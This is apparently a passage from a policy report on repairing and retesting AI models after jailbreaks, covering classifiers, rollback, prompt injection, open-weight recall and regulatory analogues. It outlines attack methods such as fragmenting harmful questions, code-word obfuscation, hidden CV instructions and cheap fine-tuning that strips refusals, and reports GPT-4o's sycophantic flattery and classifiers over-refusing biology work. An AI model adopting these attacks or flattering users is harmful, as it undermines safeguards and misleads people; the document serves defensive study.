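Limiting an agent's tools is more dependable. If an agent can't send email, no prompt can make it send email. But removing a tool makes the agent less useful to customers, and some of them will have built a business process around that tool.

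Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on examples of the behaviour the developer wants. It can also seriously weaken the model's refusals of harmful requests. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents, broke down its refusals. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also weakened them, though less. A developer who fine-tunes a model to fix one problem therefore has to check that its old refusals still work.

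Retraining goes back to the original training data, or close to it. It is the only repair that can keep a model from learning something, but it takes so long that the developer would probably release the result as a new model.

These repairs work best in combination, with a crude one first and a more precise one later. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic has promised to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms the severity. Under its draft severity scale, reviewers may raise a jailbreak's rating if it exploits a fundamental capability that will take a long time to patch.

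A quick repair can also be less transparent. When Fable 5 came out, some of its safeguards were invisible to users. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic said that visible safeguards take longer to build because people can probe them, so they have to be robust. Invisible safeguards can be narrower, which the company said let it ship quickly with few false alarms. Within days of the launch, Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff" and made the safeguards visible.

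### Rolling back GPT-4o

In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm, and on Monday it started returning everyone to the previous version. The full rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems.

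OpenAI had no faulty line of code to correct. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings probably made this worse, since people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

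OpenAI's tests missed the update's sycophancy. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update. It had expected the update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance. A company that decides for itself what counts as a substantial modification could easily have decided that this update didn't qualify.

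The rollback worked because the older version was better on the problem at issue and because OpenAI ran the model on its own servers. Users also lost the update's improvements. Rollback is much less useful against jailbreaks, because an attack that works on the current version may well work on the previous one, which has had less safety training.

### What classifiers can do

A classifier is a separate model, so a developer can replace it without changing the model it protects. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) add in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* that safety training inside a model is expensive to update and leaves no further defence once an attacker gets past it.

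Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented example. The company writes a "constitution", a plain-language list of rules about what is allowed. Another model uses the rules to generate large numbers of harmful and harmless examples, and the classifiers train on them. The developer can cover a new threat by changing the rules, generating new examples and retraining the classifiers, an advantage that *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) emphasises.

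The first version used one classifier to check what users typed and another to check what the model wrote. It cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. It also raised computing costs by 23.7%, and the model refused an extra 0.38% of harmless requests. In a public contest to break the system, one participant found a universal jailbreak.

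*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that further testing exposed. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker splits a harmful question into pieces, scatters them through something innocent, such as a computer program, and has the model reassemble the question. In an obfuscation attack, the model disguises its answer, for example by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings". The output classifier checked only the answer, so it could not work out what the code words meant.

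These tricks make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74% of difficult science questions right, but only 49% under one attack and 32% under another. The gap between the two attacks is worrying because it suggests that a better attack could preserve more of the model's ability.

Anthropic's first remedy was an "exchange" classifier, which judges each answer together with the question. It was more robust but took 50% more compute to run. The company then put a classifier that needs less compute in front, which passes only suspicious conversations to the exchange classifier. In the final version, the first check is a probe, a simple calculation on the numbers the protected model already produces as it writes, so it adds almost no compute.

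People paid to attack each system tried to get it to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted a high-risk vulnerability when a single attack got the system to answer more than five of the eight with at least half as much detail as an unprotected model.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Share of real traffic refused | Computing cost of the safeguard, compared with the previous generation |
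|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Final system, with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The fall in cost is large and convincing, but the evidence on robustness is thinner. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would be expected to turn up about 3.7 vulnerabilities, and chance alone would produce one or none about 12% of the time. Attackers spent more than 1,700 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. Nobody in the paid programme found one for the two-stage system either, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

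The size of the improvement in refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop from the original 0.38%, but the drop is only about a third compared with the previous-generation system in the table, which refused 0.073%.

### The cost of false alarms

If 100 of a million requests are harmful, a classifier that catches 99% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest will block 99 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones. Only about one in 102 blocked requests will be harmful.

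Catching a bigger share of the harmful requests hardly changes this, since even a perfect catch rate would stop just one more. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.05% would spare about 9,500 harmless requests. For the same reason, a hurried patch can do more harm than good. If a developer widens the classifier so that it catches 99.5% of harmful requests but wrongly flags 2% of the rest, then for every two million requests it will stop one more harmful request and block about 20,000 more harmless ones. That could be justified if the one request might help start a pandemic, but not if the classifier is meant to prevent insults.

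When a developer only monitors traffic, a slower check can discard false alarms before any customer notices. A blocking classifier has to run while the customer waits, which is why the two-stage design helps so much. In a month of trials on real traffic, the probe in Anthropic's final system sent about 5.5% of requests to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of all requests for refusal. The second stage therefore cleared about 99% of what it received.

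False alarms mostly affect customers whose legitimate work resembles an attack, such as nurses, chemistry students and security engineers. A model with a tiny average refusal rate can still be nearly useless to a virologist.

Fable 5's biology safeguards show how long it can take to narrow a classifier. Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology requests blocked rather than delay it for weeks or months. Anthropic then spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution to allow more harmless uses, consulting experts, generating new training data, retraining the classifier, and checking that it still caught dangerous requests. The retrained classifier still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists couldn't use the model for their research.

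### Learning from a few attacks

Determined attackers adapt to published defences, so some researchers have stopped looking for a perfect defence and instead try to repair each breach quickly. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how much a developer can learn from a single successful attack.

The researchers used six jailbreak strategies, such as hiding a request in a cipher or leading the model towards a forbidden topic over several turns. The defender saw one successful example of each. A language model then wrote about 1,000 variations on each strategy, a step the researchers call proliferation, and they trained a classifier on these variations to screen prompts. They tested it on new attacks of the same kinds and on altered versions it had not seen, such as Morse code in place of a simpler cipher.

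Averaged over three protected models, this cut the success rate by 99.6% for attacks of the same kind and by 93.6% for the altered versions. Without the invented variations, attacks succeeded 12% of the time on average, compared with about 1.3% with them. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly. Another defence, which added protective text to each user's prompt, improved little with extra examples.

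The protected models are old and the attacks were well known, so these figures are weak evidence about a skilled attacker in 2026. But the approach also works in a commercial product. Ming and colleagues describe the Chinese security company Sangfor's guardrail, a classifier that screens both prompts and answers. When staff confirm that a new threat has got through, AI agents write about 4,000 training examples, check them and retrain the classifier. One round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the older manual process.

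In two months, the system closed 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on an attack in a language with little training data, and people had to take over. It also works only on single questions and answers, so it cannot handle an attack spread over a long conversation. These are the company's own results, and some of the threats were new rules about content, such as misinformation about territorial sovereignty.

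A safeguard can miss harmful requests while also blocking harmless ones. Before the updates, Sangfor's classifier caught only 43% of requests for help with gambling but wrongly blocked 67% of harmless role-play prompts. A patch that only made the classifier stricter would have blocked even more harmless prompts. The agents therefore write harmless examples that closely resemble the harmful ones, and after the role-play update the classifier wrongly blocked less than 2% of harmless role-play prompts.

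Sangfor also checks for damage to earlier repairs. A new version ships only if it scores at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and loses no more than five points on any previous one. Because each version is compared only with the one before it, small losses could add up over many rounds, though they didn't over the six rounds that Ming and colleagues report. The checks didn't prevent a four-point drop in the classifier's score on a general safety benchmark after the gambling update, though it recovered most of those points in the next round.

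Automatic updates depend on finding the attack first. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a guardrail that learns from prompts that look unusual, and needed a median of two training updates to reach its best defence against a new attack. But when Ming and colleagues tested it on two new kinds of misinformation, it never adapted, because the wording didn't look unusual. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) instead searches for new jailbreak datasets and research papers, for example every week or month, so it can't learn about attacks that people keep secret.

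Detection can easily take longer than repair. OpenAI's Medicare breach went unnoticed for up to 54 days. If a jailbreak circulated undetected for that long, cutting the repair from 90 hours to 16 would shorten the exposure by only about 5%. Peng and colleagues also warn that rapid response may not be enough where a single harmful answer can do great damage. Rapid response suits fraud or spam, where the first few successes are tolerable, much better than it suits biological weapons.

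### Why prompt injection may never go away

CAISI hijacked ChatGPT Agent by hiding instructions in what the agent read, which is a form of prompt injection. David C explains why prompt injection is so hard to fix in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025.

SQL injection is a nearly 30-year-old attack on databases. The attacker types a database command into a form that expects, say, a name, and the database runs it. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text separately so that the database never treats the text as a command. A website that uses them properly is safe from this attack.

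A language model has no equivalent separation. The developer's instructions and the stranger's email reach it as one stream of text, and it predicts what comes next. Suppose a company uses a model to score job applications, and a candidate's CV contains a hidden instruction to approve the application. The developer can mark the CV as data, train the model to prioritize the developer's instructions, or scan for suspicious phrases. Each measure makes the attack less likely to work, but none makes it impossible. Blocking known phrases is especially weak because an attacker can reword them endlessly.

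David C therefore recommends assuming that some attacks will succeed and limiting what they can achieve. Ordinary software, which follows fixed rules, should restrict the model's actions. For example, a model reading text from someone should have no more privileges than that person, so an assistant that reads email from strangers could not open the company's payroll. He also suggests logging failed attempts to use tools, since attackers usually need several tries, and avoiding language models where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

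The rule is good advice, but it limits the agents that companies most want to sell. People want an assistant that reads a supplier's invoice and pays it, which is a combination the rule forbids. Asking a person to approve each payment helps, but only until they have approved so many in a row that they stop reading them.

His claim that prompt injection may never go away is a judgement about current language models, and it could turn out to be wrong if models are designed differently. For now, nobody knows how to carry out a regulator's order to "fix" prompt injection. But a developer can carry out an order to remove a particular permission or to require approval for certain actions, and an inspector can check that it has been done.

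### Copies the developer can't change

All these repairs require the developer to have access to the model, which often runs on other companies' clouds. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 through its own services first and promised to re-enable it on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as quickly as possible. A patch can face the same delay. Anthropic's newest classifiers may be even harder to add from outside, because they use a probe that needs the model's internal numbers and has to run wherever the model runs.

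Business customers often choose to stay on a fixed, dated version of a model. A hospital that has checked thousands of sample letters doesn't want their wording to change overnight. But fine-tuning a model to repair a flaw creates a new version, and customers on the old one remain exposed until they switch. The developer can announce a retirement date for the old version, which forces customers to repeat their checks, or put a new classifier in front of every version. It would make sense for contracts to promise that the model will stay the same but its safeguards may change. The hospital might then see an occasional new refusal, but its letters would read as before.

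Open-weight models are the hardest to patch because the developer can publish a corrected version but cannot install it on other people's computers or even find out who has a copy. Anyone who wants the flaw will not update. If 10,000 organisations ran a flawed model and every three months half of those still using it updated, 625 would still have the old version after a year.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found in a November 2026 report that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy, and that much of this use was hard to track. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, names Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, owner of the coding tool Cursor, as the report's main examples. The companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and inventory.

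The committees compare the models to telecommunications equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to spend billions of dollars to remove it. The committees warn that removing Chinese AI models could also take years.

The comparison is only partly convincing. Replacing radio equipment means sending crews to towers, while a company that uses a standard model through ordinary software can often switch to another within weeks, as long as it knows where the model is running. The committees' recommendations include a section on how to find where models are running. A downloaded copy also has one advantage over connected equipment, which is that its Chinese developer can't alter it remotely.

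Switching is harder for a company that has built its own model on top of someone else's. According to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*, Cursor based its coding model Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor has told the committees that it plans to explore phasing out such models. A flaw in Kimi K2.5 could remain in Composer 2, and correcting Kimi would not fix it there. Cursor would have to fix the flaw in Composer 2 or repeat its own training on the corrected Kimi. Users of Composer 2 might not know that a warning about Kimi applied to them.

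The committees also recommend banning Chinese models from federal systems and from work on federal contracts. This would reduce the government's own exposure but would not affect copies elsewhere. American developers can't recall open-weight models either.

### Testing a model that nobody can recall

Evaluators can accept some uncertainty about a model that runs on the developer's servers, because the developer can add a classifier next week or withdraw the model within hours. Once the weights are public, the developer can do neither, so evaluators have to resolve more of that uncertainty before release.

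The first difference is that the model's refusals offer little protection. Testers should assume that someone will remove them and measure what the model can do afterward. They should also fine-tune it for the dangerous task, as an attacker would. Improvements like this typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, so a developer that spent $100 million on training would need a testing budget of up to about $1 million to match a well-funded attacker. A test that only tries clever prompts is much cheaper, but it doesn't measure what the model can do once an attacker has modified it.

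Evaluators also need a wider safety margin for open-weight models. The margin for a hosted model has to last until the next test, while the margin for an open-weight model has to last as long as the model is useful to an attacker, including against tools and methods that nobody has invented yet. Evaluators can't measure that directly, so they have to set the acceptable level of ability lower than for a hosted model.

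If a model fails, the developer has to change it before release, and some changes survive tampering better than others. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the training data of several models. The models then resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on such text, far more than earlier safeguards had withstood. They could still use dangerous information in the prompt, so a model with a search tool would need separate protection. The models were also small, with about 7 billion parameters.

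A developer can get some of the benefits of recall by offering a model only through its own servers for a few months before publishing the weights. During that time, the developer could monitor how people use the model, pay people to attack it, and cancel the weight release if it found a serious problem. The delay would frustrate researchers and companies that need their own copies, and it would achieve less if a rival had already released a similar model.

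There is a fair argument against setting the bar for releasing open weights too high. Open weights let a hospital keep its data on its own machines and let outside researchers find and repair flaws that a developer has ignored. If an equally capable model is already available for download, holding back another adds little safety. Evaluators should therefore focus on what a release would add to the models people already have. But developers cannot undo a release, and each one raises the baseline for the next comparison.

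## Whether a repaired model has to be tested again

CAISI tested Anthropic's new classifier before the government lifted its controls on Fable 5 in June 2026, but no standing rule required that test. Requiring a full evaluation after every patch would delay urgent repairs.

Suppose a developer can repair a jailbreak in one day and a full evaluation takes 30 days. If customers get the patch only after the evaluation, attackers can use the flaw for 31 days instead of one. A developer that faces a month of testing for every change, however small, will also hold its repairs and ship them together a few times a year, or decide that a minor flaw isn't worth fixing.

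If a repaired model is not retested, a favourable result describes a version that has since changed. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's existing refusals, and a stricter classifier can block legitimate requests from nurses and security engineers. An outdated result matters less while CAISI's findings are only advice, because the developer loses no formal status when they go out of date. It would matter a great deal under a licensing scheme such as the MONITOR Act's, where someone would have to decide whether the licence still applies to the patched model.

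Makers of encryption software, medical devices and internet-connected products already face versions of this problem.

### Encryption software

When American federal agencies encrypt data, they generally have to use hardware or software, called cryptographic modules, that NIST has validated. An accredited laboratory tests each module, and NIST and its Canadian partner review the results and issue a certificate for a specific version.

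*Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (Celi, Calis and colleagues, 2026) reports that testing and validating a cryptographic module could take up to two years in recent years, while software makers release new versions every few weeks or months. According to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*, one Intel module had spent at least 341 days on NIST's list of modules in process by May 2026, 250 of them waiting for a review to start. NIST is automating parts of the process, but the project has so far concentrated on first submissions and left security repairs for a later phase.

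In *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs* (2016, last updated August 2026), NIST calls this a dilemma for users, because they should patch promptly but a patch can invalidate the configuration that the laboratory tested. Until the repaired version is validated, only the flawed one has a certificate. NIST still strongly recommends patching first and validating the new version quickly afterwards.

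FedRAMP, the federal programme that vets cloud services for government use, similarly prefers, in general, a patched module without a certificate to a validated one with a known flaw, unless other protections already deal with the flaw (FedRAMP, 2025). Cloud providers that rely on updated versions must keep evidence that each major version goes to NIST within six months of release.

The amount of retesting depends on the change. Under NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Management Manual* (2025), a repair for a publicly listed vulnerability goes through a shorter process. The laboratory confirms that the security changes only correct that vulnerability, tests the requirements they affect, and runs some of the standard regression tests, which check that older functions still work. Once NIST validates the new version, it normally revokes the old one. A broader update must stay below a 30% change in each of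 several categories, such as security services and self-tests, and pass all the regression tests. If the changes don't qualify for any shorter process, the product counts as a new module and needs full testing.

AI regulators could copy most of this, including the order of patching first, retesting briefly, and then withdrawing the old result. But the laboratory can confirm that nothing else has changed by reading the source code. Nobody can confirm that after fine-tuning by comparing a model's parameters, and there would be nothing sensible to measure against a 30% limit.

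The method works much better for repairs outside the model. An evaluator can compute a checksum, a short code that changes if a file changes, to confirm that the weights are the same ones it tested. If they match, the earlier capability scores still apply, and only the safeguards need a new test.

FedRAMP's *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026), which takes effect in phases until mid-2027, lets cloud providers use updated versions of a validated module, but this permission doesn't cover any new algorithm that an update adds. An AI scheme could likewise let the earlier evaluation cover a repair, but not any new tool or ability that came with it.

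### Medical devices with AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges a medical device at one point in time and generally requires a new submission for significant later changes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. This approach suits devices whose design rarely changes, such as hip implants, better than software that its maker keeps retraining. In December 2022, Congress wrote an alternative into law, the predetermined change control plan, which lets the FDA approve a set of future changes in advance.

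The FDA's nonbinding guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a manufacturer's plan describe the changes it intends to make, set out how it will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan. The plan can also cover changes that the software makes automatically. The FDA may require the manufacturer to notify the agency if the device stops working as intended under the plan.

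A plan for a frontier model might cover retraining a classifier on newly reported jailbreaks. The developer would promise to release the new classifier only if it blocked those jailbreaks, still blocked earlier ones, and refused no more than an agreed share of harmless requests. Sangfor's automatic updates already have to pass a similar check, though the company sets the limits itself. With an approved plan, the developer could ship a repair the same day, and the evaluator would have to examine the method only once.

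A medical device, however, has a narrow purpose, and doctors can often establish the right answer. A manufacturer can check a tumour detector against biopsies, for example. A frontier model has many uses, and its developer can't describe next month's jailbreak in advance. Approving the plan would therefore mean approving a testing procedure without knowing what it would be used on. Such a plan would suit routine classifier updates but not fine-tuning, which can change behaviour that nobody thought to include in the plan.

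Many small approved changes could also add up to a large one, so an AI evaluator would still need to compare each version with the last one it fully evaluated. The FDA does something similar when a manufacturer seeks clearance for a new device by comparing it with an older one that has a plan. According to the December 2024 text of the guidance, the FDA compares the new device with the older one as originally authorised, before any changes under the plan.

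Most makers of AI-enabled devices don't use these plans, according to RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. A manufacturer that updates a device once every two years may find a plan more trouble than a new submission. AI developers patch their models far more often, so they would have more reason to write a plan.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software that connects to other devices or networks. The main duties apply from December 2027. Manufacturers will have to identify and document vulnerabilities and the components in their products, according to Danish Standards' *Essential cybersecurity requirements and definitions* (2025). They will also have to repair vulnerabilities without delay, test their products' security regularly, and, where technically feasible, ship security updates separately from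 new features.

The Act's recitals, which explain how to interpret it, address retesting more directly. A security update that reduces risk without altering the product's intended purpose is not a substantial modification, even if it changes some functions or performance solely to reduce that risk. A feature update can be a substantial modification if it changes the product's original functions and increases the risk, whether or not it is combined with a security update.

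This is a good rule for AI models as well, but following it would take some discipline. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update, for example, combined several changes. Evaluators can see what a repair did if the developer ships it separately.

The distinction between security updates and riskier changes is harder to apply to AI models than to ordinary software. A programmer can usually tell whether a correction makes ordinary software safer, but a developer can find out whether fine-tuning has made a model safer only by testing it. Exempting AI repairs from testing because they reduce risk would therefore mean assuming the result of the test.

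The Act may also be a poor fit for AI customers who want to keep an older version. Under the recitals that Prighter reproduces, manufacturers should be able to provide minor security updates for only the latest version of their software. A hospital that chooses to stay on an older model would then have to switch to the latest one and repeat its own checks to get the repair. Because the Act regulates products, it covers online services mainly where a product depends on them, so much of the use of hosted models may fall outside it.

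### What a limited retest should contain

A limited retest should show whether the repair works and what it has broken, and it should take days rather than weeks. It would have four parts.

After a repair, testers should repeat the prompts from the reported attack many times, then vary the wording, the language, the way the request is disguised and the number of turns. Ideally, the person who reported the flaw should be one of the testers. The developer shouldn't see the variations before the test, because it could train the classifier on them.

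Rerunning a standard set of earlier attacks shows whether the repair has reopened an old flaw. As with other tests, the evaluator should keep part of the set secret and replace some of it regularly.

Testers can skip most capability checks if a checksum shows that the model's weights haven't changed. Otherwise, they should rerun a short selection of the dangerous-capability tests and some ordinary tasks, with the safeguards outside the model switched off. A lower biology score could mean that the model has lost some knowledge or that it has become less likely to reveal it, in which case a jailbreak might still extract it.

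**Refusals of harmless requests.** This part is needed because a classifier that blocked everything would score perfectly on the first two. It requires a large sample. If the old safeguards wrongly refused 0.05% of harmless requests and the new ones refuse 0.1%, a test of 1,000 requests would produce on average 0.5 wrongful refusals before the patch and 1 after, too few to tell the two apart. Developers can run both classifiers on the same large sample of real traffic and have people review only the requests where the classifiers disagree. They should also report separate results for professions such as virology and computer security.

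### What 300 clean trials show

No number of successful tests can show that an attack never works, but testers can put an upper limit on how often it does. Let p be the unknown share of attempts that get past the repaired safeguards. If the attempts are independent, the chance that none of n attempts succeeds is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

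(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Solving this gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, p is very close to 3/n unless n is small. So 300 clean trials support a failure rate below 1%, and 3,000 support a rate below 0.1%.

If some of the attempts succeed, testers need more trials to support the same claim.

| Successful attacks in the test | Trials needed to support a rate below 1% | Trials needed to support a rate below 0.1% |
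|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 775 | 7,750 |

The developer has to choose the number of trials beforehand. If it keeps testing until the figures look good, or repairs each failure and runs the same prompts again, the bound no longer holds.

An attack that succeeds less than 1% of the time can still get through if someone repeats it often enough. To be 95% confident that someone who tries 1,000 times has at most a 5% chance of succeeding at least once, testers would need about 58,000 trials with no successes. Automated tests can run that many trials for a single kind of attack, provided an automatic grader can reliably recognise a harmful answer.

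### Why an attacker breaks the calculation

The trials in a retest are often less independent than they look. Suppose testers write 30 versions of each of ten attacks, and none succeeds. If the 300 trials were independent, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate would be about 1%. But if the versions of each attack tend to succeed or fail together, the testers have closer to ten trials, and the upper bound is about 26%.

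Real attackers cause a worse problem because they learn from each attempt. A jailbreak might require the right persona, language, disguise and answer format, with ten options for each, so that only one of 10,000 combinations works. A tester who tries 300 combinations at random has a 97% chance of finding no failures, and would then correctly conclude that the failure rate is below 1%.

An attacker who can tell from the model's answers when one of the four choices is right needs at most ten tries for each, or 40 in total. After that the attack works every time, and the attacker can post it on a forum. The tester's bound is still true for combinations chosen at random, but it doesn't apply to attackers who search one choice at a time or copy a posted attack.

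In October 2025, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The attacks beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero.

One remedy is to count attackers instead of prompts. If 20 skilled people each spend two days on the repaired safeguards and none gets through, the upper bound on the share of similar people who would succeed in two days is about 14%. This bound is much weaker than "below 1%", but it applies to a more useful quantity. It still holds only if the 20 didn't share ideas and real attackers are no more skilled or patient than the testers.

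A limited retest can give good evidence that a repair stops the known attack and hasn't done obvious damage. It gives much less evidence about whether the repair will stop new attacks, and adding more fixed prompts won't change that.

### A graded scheme and the case against it

Evaluators could match the amount of retesting to the repair, as NIST does. The table shows one way to do this, with illustrative deadlines.

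| Level | When it applies | What happens before users get the change | What happens afterwards | Status of the earlier evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency patch with notice | People are exploiting a serious flaw, or could do so easily | The developer runs quick checks and notifies the evaluator the same day | Limited retest within 14 days | Provisional, and lapses if the retest is late |
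| Limited retest | A routine repair without new abilities | The developer runs the four-part test | The evaluator repeats a sample of the tests | Stands, with the new safeguard results added |
| Full evaluation | The repair adds abilities or tools, a limited retest gives a worrying result, or many small repairs have added up | The evaluator tests the whole system | The normal schedule restarts | Replaced |

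Without the 14-day limit, a developer could call every patch an emergency and never return for the test. Each published result would list the model version, the safeguards version and the date, so customers could see whether it applied to what they were using.

The most practical objection to retesting is that public evaluators don't have enough people. Suppose 48 new models a year each receive ten patches, and a limited retest takes five days. Evaluators would have an average of about 6.6 retests in progress at once, compared with 3.9 pre-release evaluations, which take 30 days each. If developers ran the retests and evaluators repeated one in ten, the evaluators' average would fall to about 0.7, but developers alone would check most of their repairs.

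Someone also has to assign each repair to a level. The developer knows the most about the repair but also has the most to gain from a low level. NIST partly avoids this conflict of interest by having an accredited laboratory confirm the category, and NIST can reject the laboratory's choice. No equivalent laboratories exist yet for frontier models.

A graded scheme could also lead developers to choose worse repairs. Adding a classifier would require a lighter test than fine-tuning the model, so a company in a hurry might keep adding classifiers around a weakness that it ought to correct in the model itself. A customer who reads that a model "passed its retest" may also think the model is secure, even though the retest covered mostly known attacks.

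Some critics would go further and drop retests of individual patches. They could argue that skilled attackers working on the live system all year, along with a full evaluation every six months, would find more than a series of short tests that a developer learns to pass. This argument is strong for new attacks but weaker for damage caused by the patch itself. An inexpensive automated test can detect a broken refusal within hours, while the same fault might otherwise remain for months until the next full evaluation.

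For a model on the developer's own servers, it seems right to patch first and test afterwards, since the developer can usually undo a bad patch within about a day. But nobody can recall a corrected version of an open-weight model, just as nobody can recall the original, so the limited retest should come before the developer publishes it, even though people will keep using the flawed version in the meantime.
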